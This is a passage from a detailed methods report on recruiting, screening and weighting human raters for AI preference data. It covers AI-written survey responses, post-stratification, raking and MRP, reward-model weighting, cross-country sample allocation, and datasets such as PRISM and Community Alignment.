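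The suspected AI users also gave significantly different answers from the other participants on six of nine opinion questions that needed only a click. For instance, they were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces. Only 67% of them passed a comprehension question that language models answer easily, compared with 91% of the others. This suggests that many used a chatbot for the writing and clicked carelessly through the rest. A machine-written comment is therefore a reason to doubt the rating submitted with it.

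On MTurk, 41% of participants in the standard survey came from closely related internet addresses, while none on Prolific did. Some of these MTurk participants may have been working together, or may have been one person with several accounts.

### The dispute over automated respondents

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (PNAS, November 2025), Westwood tested a program that takes surveys without human help. The program passed 99.8% of standard attention checks over 6,000 trials. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer came from a human, but acknowledged that nobody had a precise measure of how often such programs take part in surveys.

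Rothschild, Barari and three colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argued that his test shows what is possible but not how common it is. Completing one survey is much easier than joining a panel, maintaining a believable identity and going unnoticed across many studies, which Westwood had not tested. They also objected that he had withheld his code. One of the five works for Prolific, and another used to advise it. PNAS rejected their letter on 22 May 2026, and they published it themselves. Settling how common the problem is will take evidence from real panels, which the rejection doesn't provide.

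Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, looked for automated respondents in the 5,200-person comparison of online panels that Osbourne reported. They detected AI in 11% to 16% of responses on MTurk and in no more than 1% anywhere else. Differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform were several times larger than the effect of AI. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study and supplied its detection tool. In a trial, the tool correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. Westwood, who had declined an invitation to take part, pointed to Prolific's financial stake and said outsiders cannot verify the result because they lack access to the tool.

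Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) offer a more independent check in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. All nine researchers work at universities, and they have published their data. They counted anyone who failed at least one of five tests as possible AI.

| Study | What it counted | Prolific | MTurk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Suspected use of a language model in written answers | 8% | 84% |
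| Zhang and colleagues | Failure on any of five AI tests | 6% | 41% |
| Gordon and colleagues | Fully automated respondents | 1% or less | 11–16% |

The studies counted different things, which probably explains much of the variation. A person who pastes in one paragraph from a chatbot could count in the first row but not the last. All three studies found far more problems on MTurk than on Prolific. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 6% of Prolific participants failed the tests, which was not significantly higher than the 2.4% who failed them in person. The rates on five other platforms ranged from 9% to 20%.

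In the same study, suspected AI responses changed a result. MTurk respondents rated using AI to complete surveys as more ethical than people interviewed in person did, with average ratings of 2.33 and 0.86. Without the suspected AI responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, and the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant.

Odd data alone are weak evidence of automation. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* suggested, from patterns in response times, that programs might have entered one of its Prolific datasets. Chetverikov (2026) disputed this in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*. The original researchers accepted that the patterns were not enough to show that programs had entered the dataset, but maintained that the risk is real.

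Rates of AI-generated answers may not stay low. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, September 2026) compared 3,242 American participants from Prolific with 360 survey runs by nine automated agents. No single check caught every agent, although each agent failed at least one. Some agents cost nothing to run beyond the computer and electricity, which weakens the argument that automation is too expensive to be worthwhile. The study covered only one survey and treated all the Prolific participants as human, though a few may have used AI.

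Its most important result for preference data is that the agents' written answers differed clearly from people's, but their ratings on numerical scales were much closer. Preference data consist mostly of ratings and choices, where agents are hardest to tell from people. Researchers have a better chance of noticing agents' answers if they also ask raters to explain some of their choices, as PRISM did.

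### Who the checks remove

Stricter checks also remove real people. Zhang and colleagues tried 12 tests for detecting AI on 211 people in person, and more than 16% failed some of the tests. The researchers kept five tests, which wrongly flagged only 2.4%, or about five people. But the rate can be much higher in a small group than it is overall. If all five had been among 25 non-native English speakers, a fifth of that group would have been wrongly flagged.

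Non-native speakers are at particular risk of having genuine answers excluded because some use a language model to translate instructions or correct their grammar (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*). A Polish participant might choose a response herself, then ask a chatbot to put her reasons into better English. Her comment would look machine-written even though the preference was her own. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 researchers had noticed AI use. Of these, 43% cited overly fluent or generic writing as a sign of it, and 57% excluded the responses they suspected.

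Older people may read slowly enough to run out of time, or dictate their answers, which can trigger a check on typing. A slow connection can delay pages in a timed task or interrupt a video identity check. Approval ratings from past tasks can also filter people out. Xu and Malkin required a rating of 98%. Kennedy and colleagues doubted that polls meant to represent Americans of all abilities and education levels should require 95%.

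Researchers should therefore report exclusions for each group as well as the total. In this invented study, the overall rate of 6.8% would look unremarkable:

| Group | Recruited | Excluded | Exclusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 55 | 650 | 26 | 4% |
| 55 and over | 350 | 42 | 12% |
| Native English speakers | 850 | 38 | 4% |
| Non-native speakers | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| **Everyone** | **1,000** | **68** | **6.8%** |

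Non-native speakers fall from 15% of the sample to 13%. Recruiting more of them would restore their number but not necessarily their mix of English fluency, because the 30 who failed may be less comfortable in English than the 120 who passed.

Insincere people often claim to be young or Hispanic, so even a fair check should exclude more of the people who say they belong to those groups. To find out whether a check also wrongly excludes honest members, researchers can try it on people from each group whose identity they have confirmed, preferably in person. They can also calculate each group's preferences with and without the excluded answers, and should report both versions if the exclusions change the result. Fewer honest people would be excluded if researchers told participants from the start whether they may use translation tools and asked them to say when they do.

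## Weighting the data after collection

Once some quotas have gone unfilled and quality checks have removed participants, the remaining sample rarely matches its target population. Weighting can correct part of the mismatch by counting some participants' answers more than others'. Unlike PRISM's rebalancing, it doesn't discard any participants.

### Post-stratification

The simplest method, post-stratification, divides the sample and the population into cells, such as women under 45 with a degree. Everyone in a cell gets the same weight:

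$$w=\frac{\text{cell's share of the population}}{\text{cell's share of the sample}}$$

If 900 of 1,000 raters are graduates but only 60% of the population is, each graduate gets a weight of 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.67, and each non-graduate gets a weight of 0.4 ÷ 0.1, or 4. Each non-graduate then counts six times as much as a graduate. If 60% of the graduates and 30% of the non-graduates prefer a direct answer to a cautious one, weighting lowers overall support for the direct answer from 57% to 48%.

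The correction costs precision, because a large part of the result now depends on only 100 people. The effective sample size measures this cost:

$$\frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2}=\frac{(900\times\tfrac{2}{3}+100\times4)^2}{900\times(\tfrac{2}{3})^2+100\times4^2}=\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{2{,}000}=500$$

The margin of error grows from 3.1 to 4.4 points. Removing graduates at random until the proportions matched would be worse, since it would leave only 250 people.

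The formula ignores any link between weights and answers, so it can overstate how much weighting increases the variance of an estimate. Rieke (2025), in *Weighting and Its Consequences*, used simulations to study when weighting increases this variance and when it reduces it. If 95% of graduates and 5% of non-graduates preferred the direct answer, the weighted margin of error would be only 1.9 points, because nearly all the disagreement would be between the two groups, and weighting holds their shares fixed.

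A single very large weight can substantially reduce the effective sample size. Suppose a sample of 1,000 matches the population except that it has only one rater from a cell that makes up 2% of the population. That rater's weight is 20, and the effective sample size falls to about 735. Capping the weight at 5 would raise it to about 984, but the cell would then have only 0.5% of the total weight.

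### Raking

Post-stratification requires the population share of every combination of characteristics, but researchers often have only separate totals for each characteristic. Raking works with those totals alone. It adjusts the sample to match one characteristic at a time and repeats the cycle until all of them match, as *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) explains.

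Suppose the 1,000 raters also differ in age, and half the population is under 45. The table shows how much each group counts after each step.

| Group | Raters | After matching education | After matching age | After repeating until both match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates under 45 | 600 | 400 | 357 | 364 |
| Graduates 45 and over | 300 | 200 | 227 | 236 |
| Non-graduates under 45 | 40 | 160 | 143 | 136 |
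| Non-graduates 45 and over | 60 | 240 | 273 | 264 |

Matching education leaves the under-45s with a total weight of 560 instead of 500, so the second step multiplies their weights by 500/560 and older people's weights by 500/440. The graduates' weights then add up to 584 instead of 600, so the cycle repeats, with smaller adjustments each time.

Raking has the same weakness as separate quotas because it matches each population total but relies on the sample for how traits combine. If graduates were equally common in both age groups, the population would have 200 younger non-graduates in every 1,000 people, but the raked sample would have only 136.

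Small categories also cause problems, so researchers often merge them before weighting. *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026) required each raking category in its comparisons to contain at least 5% of the sample, and therefore combined American states into four regions.

### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

Multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP, can keep the states separate. Researchers first fit a statistical model that predicts people's answers from their characteristics. They then use it to estimate the answer in every cell, including small ones, and combine the estimates by population share:

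$$\text{population estimate}=\sum_c P_c\,\hat{\theta}_c$$

Here $P_c$ is the cell's share of the population and $\hat{\theta}_c$ is the model's estimate for that cell.

The multilevel model places each estimate between the cell's own average and the figure that its characteristics would predict. In a simplified version, a cell with $n$ raters gets:

$$\hat{\theta}_c=\frac{n}{n+k}\times\text{cell average}+\frac{k}{n+k}\times\text{prediction}$$

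The constant $k$ is large when cells tend to be close to their predictions. Suppose $k$ is 25 and the model predicts 55% support for the direct answer in a cell where 80% of raters chose it. The estimate is 59% if the cell has five raters and 75% if it has 100.

Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) pulls estimates for small groups toward the overall pattern. This keeps a few people's answers from distorting the result, but it can also hide real differences between small groups. Prolific (2024) used MRP for a poll of about 2,000 participants and warned that estimates for combinations of two characteristics were more likely to converge because each relied on fewer responses. Petrova and colleagues used a similar approach for their overall chatbot ranking.

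| Method | Population data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Post-stratification | Share of the population in every cell | Small cells give erratic results |
| Raking | Separate totals for each characteristic | Combinations may still be wrong |
| MRP | Share of the population in every cell | Small cells depend heavily on the model |

For all three methods, researchers also need to know which cell each rater belongs to, so they must record raters' characteristics in the same categories as the population data.

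### Weights in preference training

Developers train a reward model by minimising a loss, which is a penalty for predicting raters' choices badly. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) uses the standard loss, which for one comparison is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. To weight the data, developers can multiply the loss for each comparison by the rater's weight $w_i$ before adding the losses up, or they can leave the loss unchanged and draw comparisons for training with probabilities proportional to the weights.

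Weighting can change a chatbot's behaviour much more than it changes a survey result. Suppose all 1,000 raters in the first example compare the same two answers, and the developer tunes the chatbot with the penalty strength of 0.1 used earlier. A chatbot that used to give the two answers equally often would then give the direct one about 94% of the time if the data were unweighted, and 31% of the time if they were weighted. The weighted figure of 48% has a margin of error of 4.4 points, so the data don't show which answer most people prefer, but tuning would still favour the cautious one.

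Some training methods use weights to account for unreliable feedback. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving less weight to inconsistent raters, and *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) weights each comparison by how far reliable raters agree on it. Weighting by agreement can work against population weights. If non-graduates often disagree with graduates, it gives the least weight to the comparisons that fairer representation would change most.

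Researchers can also apply the weights after fitting a model, which *Benchmarking sample-based estimates to population values* (2026) presents as an alternative to weighting during fitting. This suits rankings of finished chatbots, because researchers can estimate a ranking for each group and then combine the rankings. To tune a single chatbot, developers would first have to combine the predictions for each group into one score per response.

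### Copying ratings from underrepresented groups

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, by Eckman, Ma and colleagues, tests a third way to use weights. Their method, population-aligned instance replication, rescales the weights, rounds them to whole numbers and includes each rating that many times in the training data. Weights of 0.67 and 4 become 1 and 6, so each non-graduate's ratings would appear six times.

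The researchers started with 3,000 tweets and 12 people's judgements of whether each one was offensive. They then simulated a population with two equally common types of people. Type A was less likely than the original raters to call a tweet offensive and type B was more likely, by between 5 and 30 percentage points. They trained text classifiers on four versions of the data:

| Training data | Type A ratings per tweet | Type B ratings per tweet |
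|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced | 6 | 3 |
| More unbalanced | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted | 6 | 3, each included twice |

The main test was calibration, measured as the average gap between a classifier's predicted probability and the share of the original raters who called the tweet offensive. Classifiers trained on the adjusted data did about as well as those trained on representative data. With unbalanced data, calibration got worse as the two types differed more. The F1 score, which measures the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions, hardly differed among the four versions. Calibration is more relevant to preference training because tuning depends on how far apart the scores are as well as on which response scores higher.

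The method did not clearly help with hate speech, which was rare in the data, although the results looked better on tweets that divided the raters. The simulation was also a favourable test because, apart from chance, type was the only reason people judged a tweet differently, and the researchers knew everyone's type. Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that real raters differ in ways that are harder to identify. Copying the ratings of three type B raters also adds no new opinions, because the copies still come from the same three people.

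### A test on PRISM's raters

Sana and colleagues tested weighting on real preference data. They trained some models on their panel of 145 PRISM raters. They trained others on all 1,394 raters with usable comparisons, weighting each rater by their chance of selection in the panel lottery. An AI judge then used the 75 principles from the separate US panel to rank the models' answers to 3,000 questions.

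The largest weighted model beat its unweighted counterpart in 52.0% of comparisons, with a 95% range of 50.6% to 53.4%. The model trained on the 145 panel members beat the unweighted one in 61.8%. Better representation probably doesn't explain the difference, because Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted training objective equals the average objective across all the panels the lottery could draw. The difference may come from which 145 people were drawn, or from how the model trained on a much smaller dataset. Shortening the panel model's training did not change the order of the models.

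### Unequal numbers of comparisons

PRISM's raters supplied an average of about 41 comparisons each, but some supplied far more than others. If developers apply a weight designed for people to every comparison without adjusting for the number each rater supplied, raters with more comparisons will have too much influence.

Suppose each graduate in the first example compares 40 pairs of responses and each non-graduate compares 10. Non-graduates then supply less than 3% of the comparisons. Weights of 0.67 and 4 raise their share of the training to only 14%, rather than the intended 40%. Sana and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing each person's weight by the number of comparisons they made. Their unweighted model apparently lacked this correction, so the excess influence of prolific raters may partly explain its narrow defeat.

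Prompts are harder to balance. In PRISM, participants wrote their own, so a typical prompt has ratings from only one person. If only graduates ask about tax, the reward model learns what good tax advice looks like from graduates alone, even if non-graduates have 40% of the influence overall. Developers can avoid this by giving some prompts to raters from every group and checking the weighted balance on each prompt. In Eckman and colleagues' simulation, every tweet had ratings from both types of rater, so this balance was built in.

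### The assumption behind the weights

All these methods assume that, within a cell, people who took part would answer like those who did not. More precisely, once researchers know someone's cell, that person's answer should say nothing further about their chance of taking part:

$$P(\text{takes part}\mid\text{cell, answer})=P(\text{takes part}\mid\text{cell})$$

When this is false, weighting, like quotas, can make a good estimate worse. In the first example, 30% of the non-graduates in the sample preferred the direct answer. If 50% of all non-graduates prefer it, and the graduates in the sample are typical, the figure for the whole population is 56%. The unweighted estimate of 57% is then almost right, while the weighted estimate of 48% is 8 points too low. Verasight, a survey company, describes the same problem in political surveys. Less educated people who respond may be unusually interested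 in politics, so giving them more weight makes the public look more interested than it is.

Wildner, Bosch and Meinfelder (2026), in *Calibrating Nonresponse Bias*, work out when weighting increases bias. In one example, people with headaches are less likely to answer a survey. Headaches are more common among older people but unrelated to income overall, so the survey's average income is correct even though its respondents are younger than the population. If income varies with age, weighting to correct the age mix introduces an error into that average.

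Their result depends on three correlations in the population. Let $X$ be the characteristic used for weighting, $Y$ the answer and $Z$ the unmeasured trait that makes people take part. Before weighting, the bias is proportional to $\rho_{YZ}$. Afterwards it is approximately proportional to:

$$\rho_{YZ}-\rho_{XY}\,\rho_{XZ}$$

The approximation holds when participants vary in $Z$ almost as much as the population does. Suppose interest in AI makes people join a study, and researchers weight by age. Being younger correlates at 0.4 with interest in AI and at 0.5 with liking direct answers, so the product is 0.2.

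| Correlation between interest in AI and liking direct answers | Relative bias before weighting | Relative bias after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.30 |

Weighting helps in the first row and triples the size of the bias in the other two. Researchers can't measure the correlation in the first column from their own sample, so Wildner and colleagues recommend judging its likely sign and size from what they know about how people came to take part. Wildner and colleagues still support weighting in general.

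Choosing characteristics related to both participation and preferences makes the assumption more plausible. Chatbot use is probably a better choice than region, if a recent population figure exists. But even a long list of characteristics may not be enough, since measured characteristics explained only 4.3% of the gap in moral concern between the two AIMS samples.

### Cells with nobody in them

Weighting cannot fill an empty cell, because there are no answers to multiply. PRISM's American sample had no Asian women aged 45 to 54. Researchers could merge that cell with a neighbouring one, but this assumes that Asian women of another age want the same things. Raking could still match the totals for women, Asian people and the age group, but only by giving other people more weight. MRP would estimate the missing women's answers entirely from everyone else's.

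Weighting also can't represent people absent from the sampling frame, even when their weighting cell contains enough respondents. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (Sen and Lahiri, 2026) uses a weighting method that requires everyone in the population to have some chance of inclusion, but offline people have no chance of joining an online panel.

### How much weighting improves opt-in samples

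Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018) compared many adjustment methods on 24 benchmarks and found modest gains. The best method reduced the average error from 8.4 percentage points to about 6. Increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews improved the best result by only 0.2 points.

More recent work suggests that a different weighting method may not help much either. Sen and Lahiri reanalyzed the three opt-in samples Pew Research Center collected in 2021. They estimated each person's chance of appearing in the opt-in sample from age, gender, race, education and region, then gave more weight to people with a lower chance. On 12 yes-or-no benchmarks, the typical error was 8 to 11 points, slightly worse than the 7 to 10 points with Pew's own weights, which used more characteristics. The probability-based panels had typical errors of 3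 to 5 points.

False answers explain part of the remaining error. Weighting relies on participants' profiles being true, as Pew Research Center points out, and it can magnify the influence of people who lie. If ten of the 100 non-graduates in the first example had invented their profiles, they would make up 1% of the sample but 4% of the weighted result.

Sen and Lahiri therefore tried to correct the answers directly. They used two of the opt-in samples and two probability-based panels to estimate the typical error in opt-in answers to each question in each age group, then subtracted that error from the answers in the third opt-in sample. The third sample's typical error fell from 7.5 points to 4.3. They then combined the corrected sample with random subsets of the third probability-based panel.

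| People from the probability-based panel | Typical error, panel alone | Typical error, combined with corrected opt-in sample |
|---|---|---|
| 4,912 | 3.1 points | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 | 4.8 points | 4.0 points |
| 500 | 6.3 points | 5.4 points |
| 100 | 10.4 points | 7.9 points |

The opt-in data helped only when the panel sample was small. The correction also relied on about 20,000 interviews from the other four samples, so a team with 100 panel members and nothing else could not expect the same gain.

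Weighting can do much better when researchers have measured characteristics closely related to the survey's subject. Pollard, Robbins and Griswold (2026), in *A Demonstration of Propensity-Score Weighting to Adjust a Social Media Nonprobability Sample*, compared 822 Twitter users with a probability-based sample of 1,972 Americans. The Twitter users were younger and more liberal. After weighting on demographics, political ideology, and measures of psychology and technology use, the researchers reported that the samples no longer differed on 25 of 27 political attitudes. Weighting reduces precision, however, which makes any remaining differences harder to detect. This was also a favourable case, because ideology is closely related to political attitudes. For chatbot preferences, the nearest equivalent to ideology might be attitudes to AI.

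Most of this evidence is American. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* cites a Korean simulation of election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the bias. Nooraddini notes in *Leveraging Propensity Score Adjustment and Calibration Techniques to Reduce Response Bias* that there is still little research on correcting online survey data in developing countries.

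## Recruiting across many countries and languages

To weight a study of several countries, researchers need population figures for each country and enough participants from each. They therefore have to decide before recruiting how many people to recruit from each country and which languages participants can use.

### Dividing a sample among countries

Suppose researchers have 3,000 places for India, the United States and Italy, which have about 1,450, 340 and 59 million inhabitants. Proportional allocation gives each country the same share of the places as it has of the population. Equal allocation gives each country 1,000. Square-root allocation falls in between. If country $c$ has $N_c$ inhabitants, it receives this many of $n$ places:

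$$n\times\frac{\sqrt{N_c}}{\sum_j\sqrt{N_j}}$$

India has about 25 times as many inhabitants as Italy, so this rule gives it about five times as many places.

| Allocation | India | United States | Italy | Margin for Italy | Margin for the gap between India and Italy | Margin for all three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 2,353 | 552 | 96 | ±10.0 points | ±10.2 points | ±1.8 points |
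| Square-root | 1,779 | 862 | 359 | ±5.2 points | ±5.7 points | ±1.9 points |
| Equal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±4.4 points | ±2.5 points |

The margins of error assume random sampling and an evenly split preference, and the last column weights each country by its population. The first row adds up to 3,001 people because of rounding.

Proportional allocation suits a developer who wants one figure for everyone in the three countries, but it leaves too few Italians to say much about Italy. Equal allocation suits comparisons between countries, or a developer who plans to tune a separate model for each. Square-root allocation is a good choice for researchers who want both a combined figure and country comparisons. Compared with proportional allocation, it nearly halves the margin of error for Italy and adds little more than a tenth of a point to the combined margin.

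Unless sample sizes are proportional to population, researchers need to weight the countries before pooling them. Suppose 60% of Indians but only 40% of Americans and Italians prefer a direct answer. Across the three populations combined, 56% prefer it, but in an unweighted sample of 1,000 people from each country, only 47% do. A developer who trains one reward model on all the ratings without weights makes the same error.

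### Allocating places by region

Researchers studying dozens of countries can rarely afford a useful sample in each, so they often set quotas for whole regions. The country with the most active panel members may then fill most of its region's quota.

PRISM limited this risk by running 33 country-specific studies outside Britain and the United States, sized to recruit similar numbers of participants from each world region. But Kirk and colleagues note that most of their regions contain few countries, so one or two can dominate a regional result.

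The national samples were also small. The British and American studies together had 727 approved participants, which leaves roughly 770 for the other 33 studies, or about 23 each. Even a random sample of 23 people has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, runs Global Dialogues, a series of public consultations about AI that allocates places to participants by population. CIP's *Global Dialogues* lists Prolific and Remesh as partners. Remesh is a platform where participants write answers and vote on one another's. Zarinah Agnew, CIP's research director, writes that there is a new round every two months. CIP describes the participants in one round as a "stratified representative sample" of 1,000 people from around 70 countries.

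Prolific says that each region receives places in proportion to its share of the world's population. Southeast Asia, with 8.5% of the world's people, would get 85 of 1,000 places. Where Prolific had plenty of participants, it also balanced the sample by sex and country. Where people were harder to reach, places were open to anyone in the region, first come, first served.

Under that rule, a region's total can look right even when its mix of countries is badly wrong. Suppose Southeast Asia were one of the hard-to-reach regions, and Prolific could reach 1,000 people in the Philippines but only 100 in Indonesia, which has more than twice the population. If everyone responded equally quickly, Filipinos would take about 77 of the 85 places. Readers would notice this only if they had the number of participants from each country.

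The count of 70 countries also needs explaining, since Prolific normally accepts members from only 37. Either Prolific recruited outside its usual list for this project, or the count includes something other than where people live, such as where they were born. With an average of 14 people per country, the sample can support a worldwide estimate and rough regional ones, but not national ones.

### Minimum numbers for each country

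For *D3CODE* (2024), Davani, Díaz and colleagues asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive they found English-language social media comments. They recruited through an online survey pool, which they do not name. They set a minimum of 500 people for each of eight regions, which they met, and 100 for each country, which they missed only in South Korea and Qatar. Their sample included Ghana, Nigeria, Egypt, India and Vietnam, none of which PRISM's source covered. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), a companion paper on the same participants, reports that the researchers also tried to recruit in Eastern Europe but stopped because of Russia's war in Ukraine.

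Within each region, Davani and colleagues aimed to recruit no more than 60% men or 60% women, no more than 60% people aged 18 to 30, and at least 15% people aged 50 or over. The last target was the hardest to meet, and people aged 50 or over made up 13% of the sample in Latin America and 10% in Sub-Saharan Africa. Because the quotas applied to regions, individual countries could also miss them. About 62% of Dutch participants were aged 18 to 30, compared with 47% for Western Europe as a whole.

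Regions may also group countries that have little in common. In six of the eight regions, participants agreed with each other significantly more than with people elsewhere. The exceptions were the "Indian Cultural Sphere", which combined India with Singapore, and the "Sinosphere", which combined China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam. An average for the Sinosphere might not describe any of the four countries well.

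Davani and colleagues list comments that most raters in some regions called offensive and most raters in others did not. These examples are weaker evidence than the overall pattern, because the design guaranteed only three raters per region for each comment. If 60% of people in each of two regions find a comment offensive, the majority votes of three raters from each region will differ 46% of the time.

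OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a smaller study in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked chatbot responses on subjects on which people's values differ. OpenAI does not name the recruiter or describe any quotas. About a third of the participants lived in the United States. If the rest were spread evenly, each of the other 18 countries had about 37 participants. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of 16 points.

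OpenAI then compared the rankings with its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. That average could easily hide lower agreement in some countries. If people in one of the smaller countries agreed only half the time, the overall figure would fall by about one percentage point.

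OpenAI's researchers reused the study's results in a second project, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which turned the criteria that participants had written and rated into scoring guides for 986 prompts. On average, about 17 people contributed to each prompt's criteria. If they resembled the whole sample, five or six lived in the United States, while a typical other country supplied less than one. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The shorter version of each guide keeps only a few highly rated criteria, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants.

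The test of the guides included 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries. In both groups, participants preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time. This suggests that the criteria apply beyond the people who wrote them, but fewer than ten new participants per country, on average, is too few to show where the criteria fail.

### Community Alignment's two samples

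*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes two separate samples that Meta's researchers collected, and the dataset they released came from the less well-matched one.

The survey company YouGov recruited the first sample, with 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. It matched each national sample to the population on age, gender, education and region, and also on race in the United States. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help with public speaking, and chose one of four responses to each. Meta's researchers had earlier tested prompts like these with about 200 people per country on Remesh.

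The survey found that preferences varied widely within every country but little between countries. For everyday requests like these, which people researchers recruit within a country may therefore matter more than how many they recruit from each country. However, the prompts mostly avoided politics, and D3CODE's raters differed by region when they judged offensive language.

The second sample produced the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. A labelling vendor, which Meta's researchers do not name, hired the raters in two waves, in April and May and in September and October 2025. It paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Half the raters completed at least 26 conversations, and one completed 249.

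Meta's researchers asked the vendor to recruit samples that matched each country's generative AI users in age, gender and education, and its whole population in ethnicity. The first wave of recruitment missed these targets, so the second focused on underrepresented groups. The researchers then used an algorithm designed for selecting citizens' assemblies to pick a balanced subset in each country.

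| Country | All raters | Balanced subset | Aged 55 or over, all raters | Aged 55 or over, balanced subset | Some postgraduate study, balanced subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,192 | 775 | 4% | 6% | 29% |
| Brazil | 703 | 575 | 8% | 8% | 21% |
| United States | 672 | 350 | 12% | 18% | 41% |
| Italy | 531 | 290 | 9% | 16% | 40% |
| France | 505 | 225 | 8% | 17% | 48% |

The subsets come within 5% of their targets for age, gender and ethnicity, except for the share of people aged 55 or over in France and Italy, which is within 10%. They do not match the targets for education, and the researchers did not try to balance politics. Because the age targets describe AI users, the subsets contain far fewer older people than a census match would. PRISM balanced its national samples on the same three characteristics but used census targets, so the two datasets represent different populations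 even where they cover the same country.

"Ethnicity" also means something different in each country. The American categories include Black, Asian and Hispanic. In France, where official figures on ethnicity are limited, the researchers balanced immigrants and non-immigrants. In Italy they balanced Italians and foreign nationals, and in India they balanced Indo-Aryan, Dravidian and other groups. These are reasonable substitutes, but a French subset can meet its target and still have too few French-born members of ethnic minorities.

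Many raters over 55 had such difficulty with the software that staff had to help them by video call, and some never finished. Men made up 69% of all the Indian raters, and the balanced subset was 54% male only because it left out more than 400 people.

The sizes of the subsets reflect this history more than any plan for allocating participant places. The subsets include more people from Brazil than from the United States, although Brazil has a smaller population. Developers who pool the countries should therefore set their own weights.

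| Project | People and countries | Language | Source | Quotas or targets | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 in 38 countries | English | Prolific | Census match in Britain and the United States; region and sex elsewhere | Skews White, Western and educated |
| Community Alignment survey | 15,000 in 5 countries | Local languages | YouGov | Age, gender, education and region; race in the United States | Only 60 prompts, none of them participants' own |
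| Community Alignment dataset | 3,603 in 5 countries | Local languages, with instructions in English | Unnamed labelling vendor | Age, gender, education and ethnicity | Balanced subsets do not match education or politics |
| D3CODE | 4,309 in 21 countries | English | Unnamed survey pool | Region, country, gender and age | Ease of access influenced the choice of countries |
| OpenAI's collective alignment study | About 1,000 in 19 countries | English to read, own language to explain | Not named | None described | Small sample; English requirement caused selection bias |
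| Global Dialogues | 1,000 from about 70 countries | — | Prolific | Region by population; sex and country in some regions | Looser control where people were hard to reach |

### When the responses hardly differ

A developer learns little from a well-designed sample if the responses raters choose between are nearly the same. Meta's researchers give the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all four responses are secular, religious raters can only pick the one they dislike least, and their preference for a faith-based answer will not appear in the data.

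To find out how often this happens, the researchers placed people and models on two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual freedom and tolerance. For most prompts in the YouGov survey, the researchers had selected three of the four responses to represent one end, the middle and the other end of a scale, and they scored these 0, 0.5 and 1. The fourth response was the default answer of Meta's Llama model. Each person's position on a scale was the average score of their choices, excluding choices of the default answer.

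An AI judge then scored 21 models' answers to the same prompts. In English, nearly all the models scored as secular and in favour of self-expression. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on both scales, which is the basis for the claim that the models' English responses matched 41% of human preferences.

The main analysis ignores default answers, which Americans chose 61% of the time, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, so the 41% cannot be read as the share of people whom the models satisfy. Ignoring these answers also leaves very little information about each person. Each participant saw about 14 prompts on the two scales, or seven per scale if they divided evenly. Without the default answers, a typical American has about three choices per scale, and scores based on so few choices vary a lot by chance. If the lowest model scores were exactly at the midpoints,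 about 40% of people who chose among the three responses at random would count as matching.

A better measure is the range of responses that raters would have seen. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt independently, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer, and 30% included one that expressed survival values. In the other 85%, raters of any background would have had no traditional answer to choose. Asking the model for four answers at once that represented diverse values raised the figures to 60% and 53%.

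They also tested whether the narrow range affects training. An AI judge, standing in for a rater with a clear and consistent preference, always picked the more traditional response to PRISM's prompts. They then trained a small Llama model on these choices, using supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation. With PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 different models, the trained model gave a more traditional answer than the untrained one in 56% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. With deliberately varied responses from a single model, the figure was 81%. Recruiting more traditional raters for PRISM would therefore have done little to teach a model their preferences.

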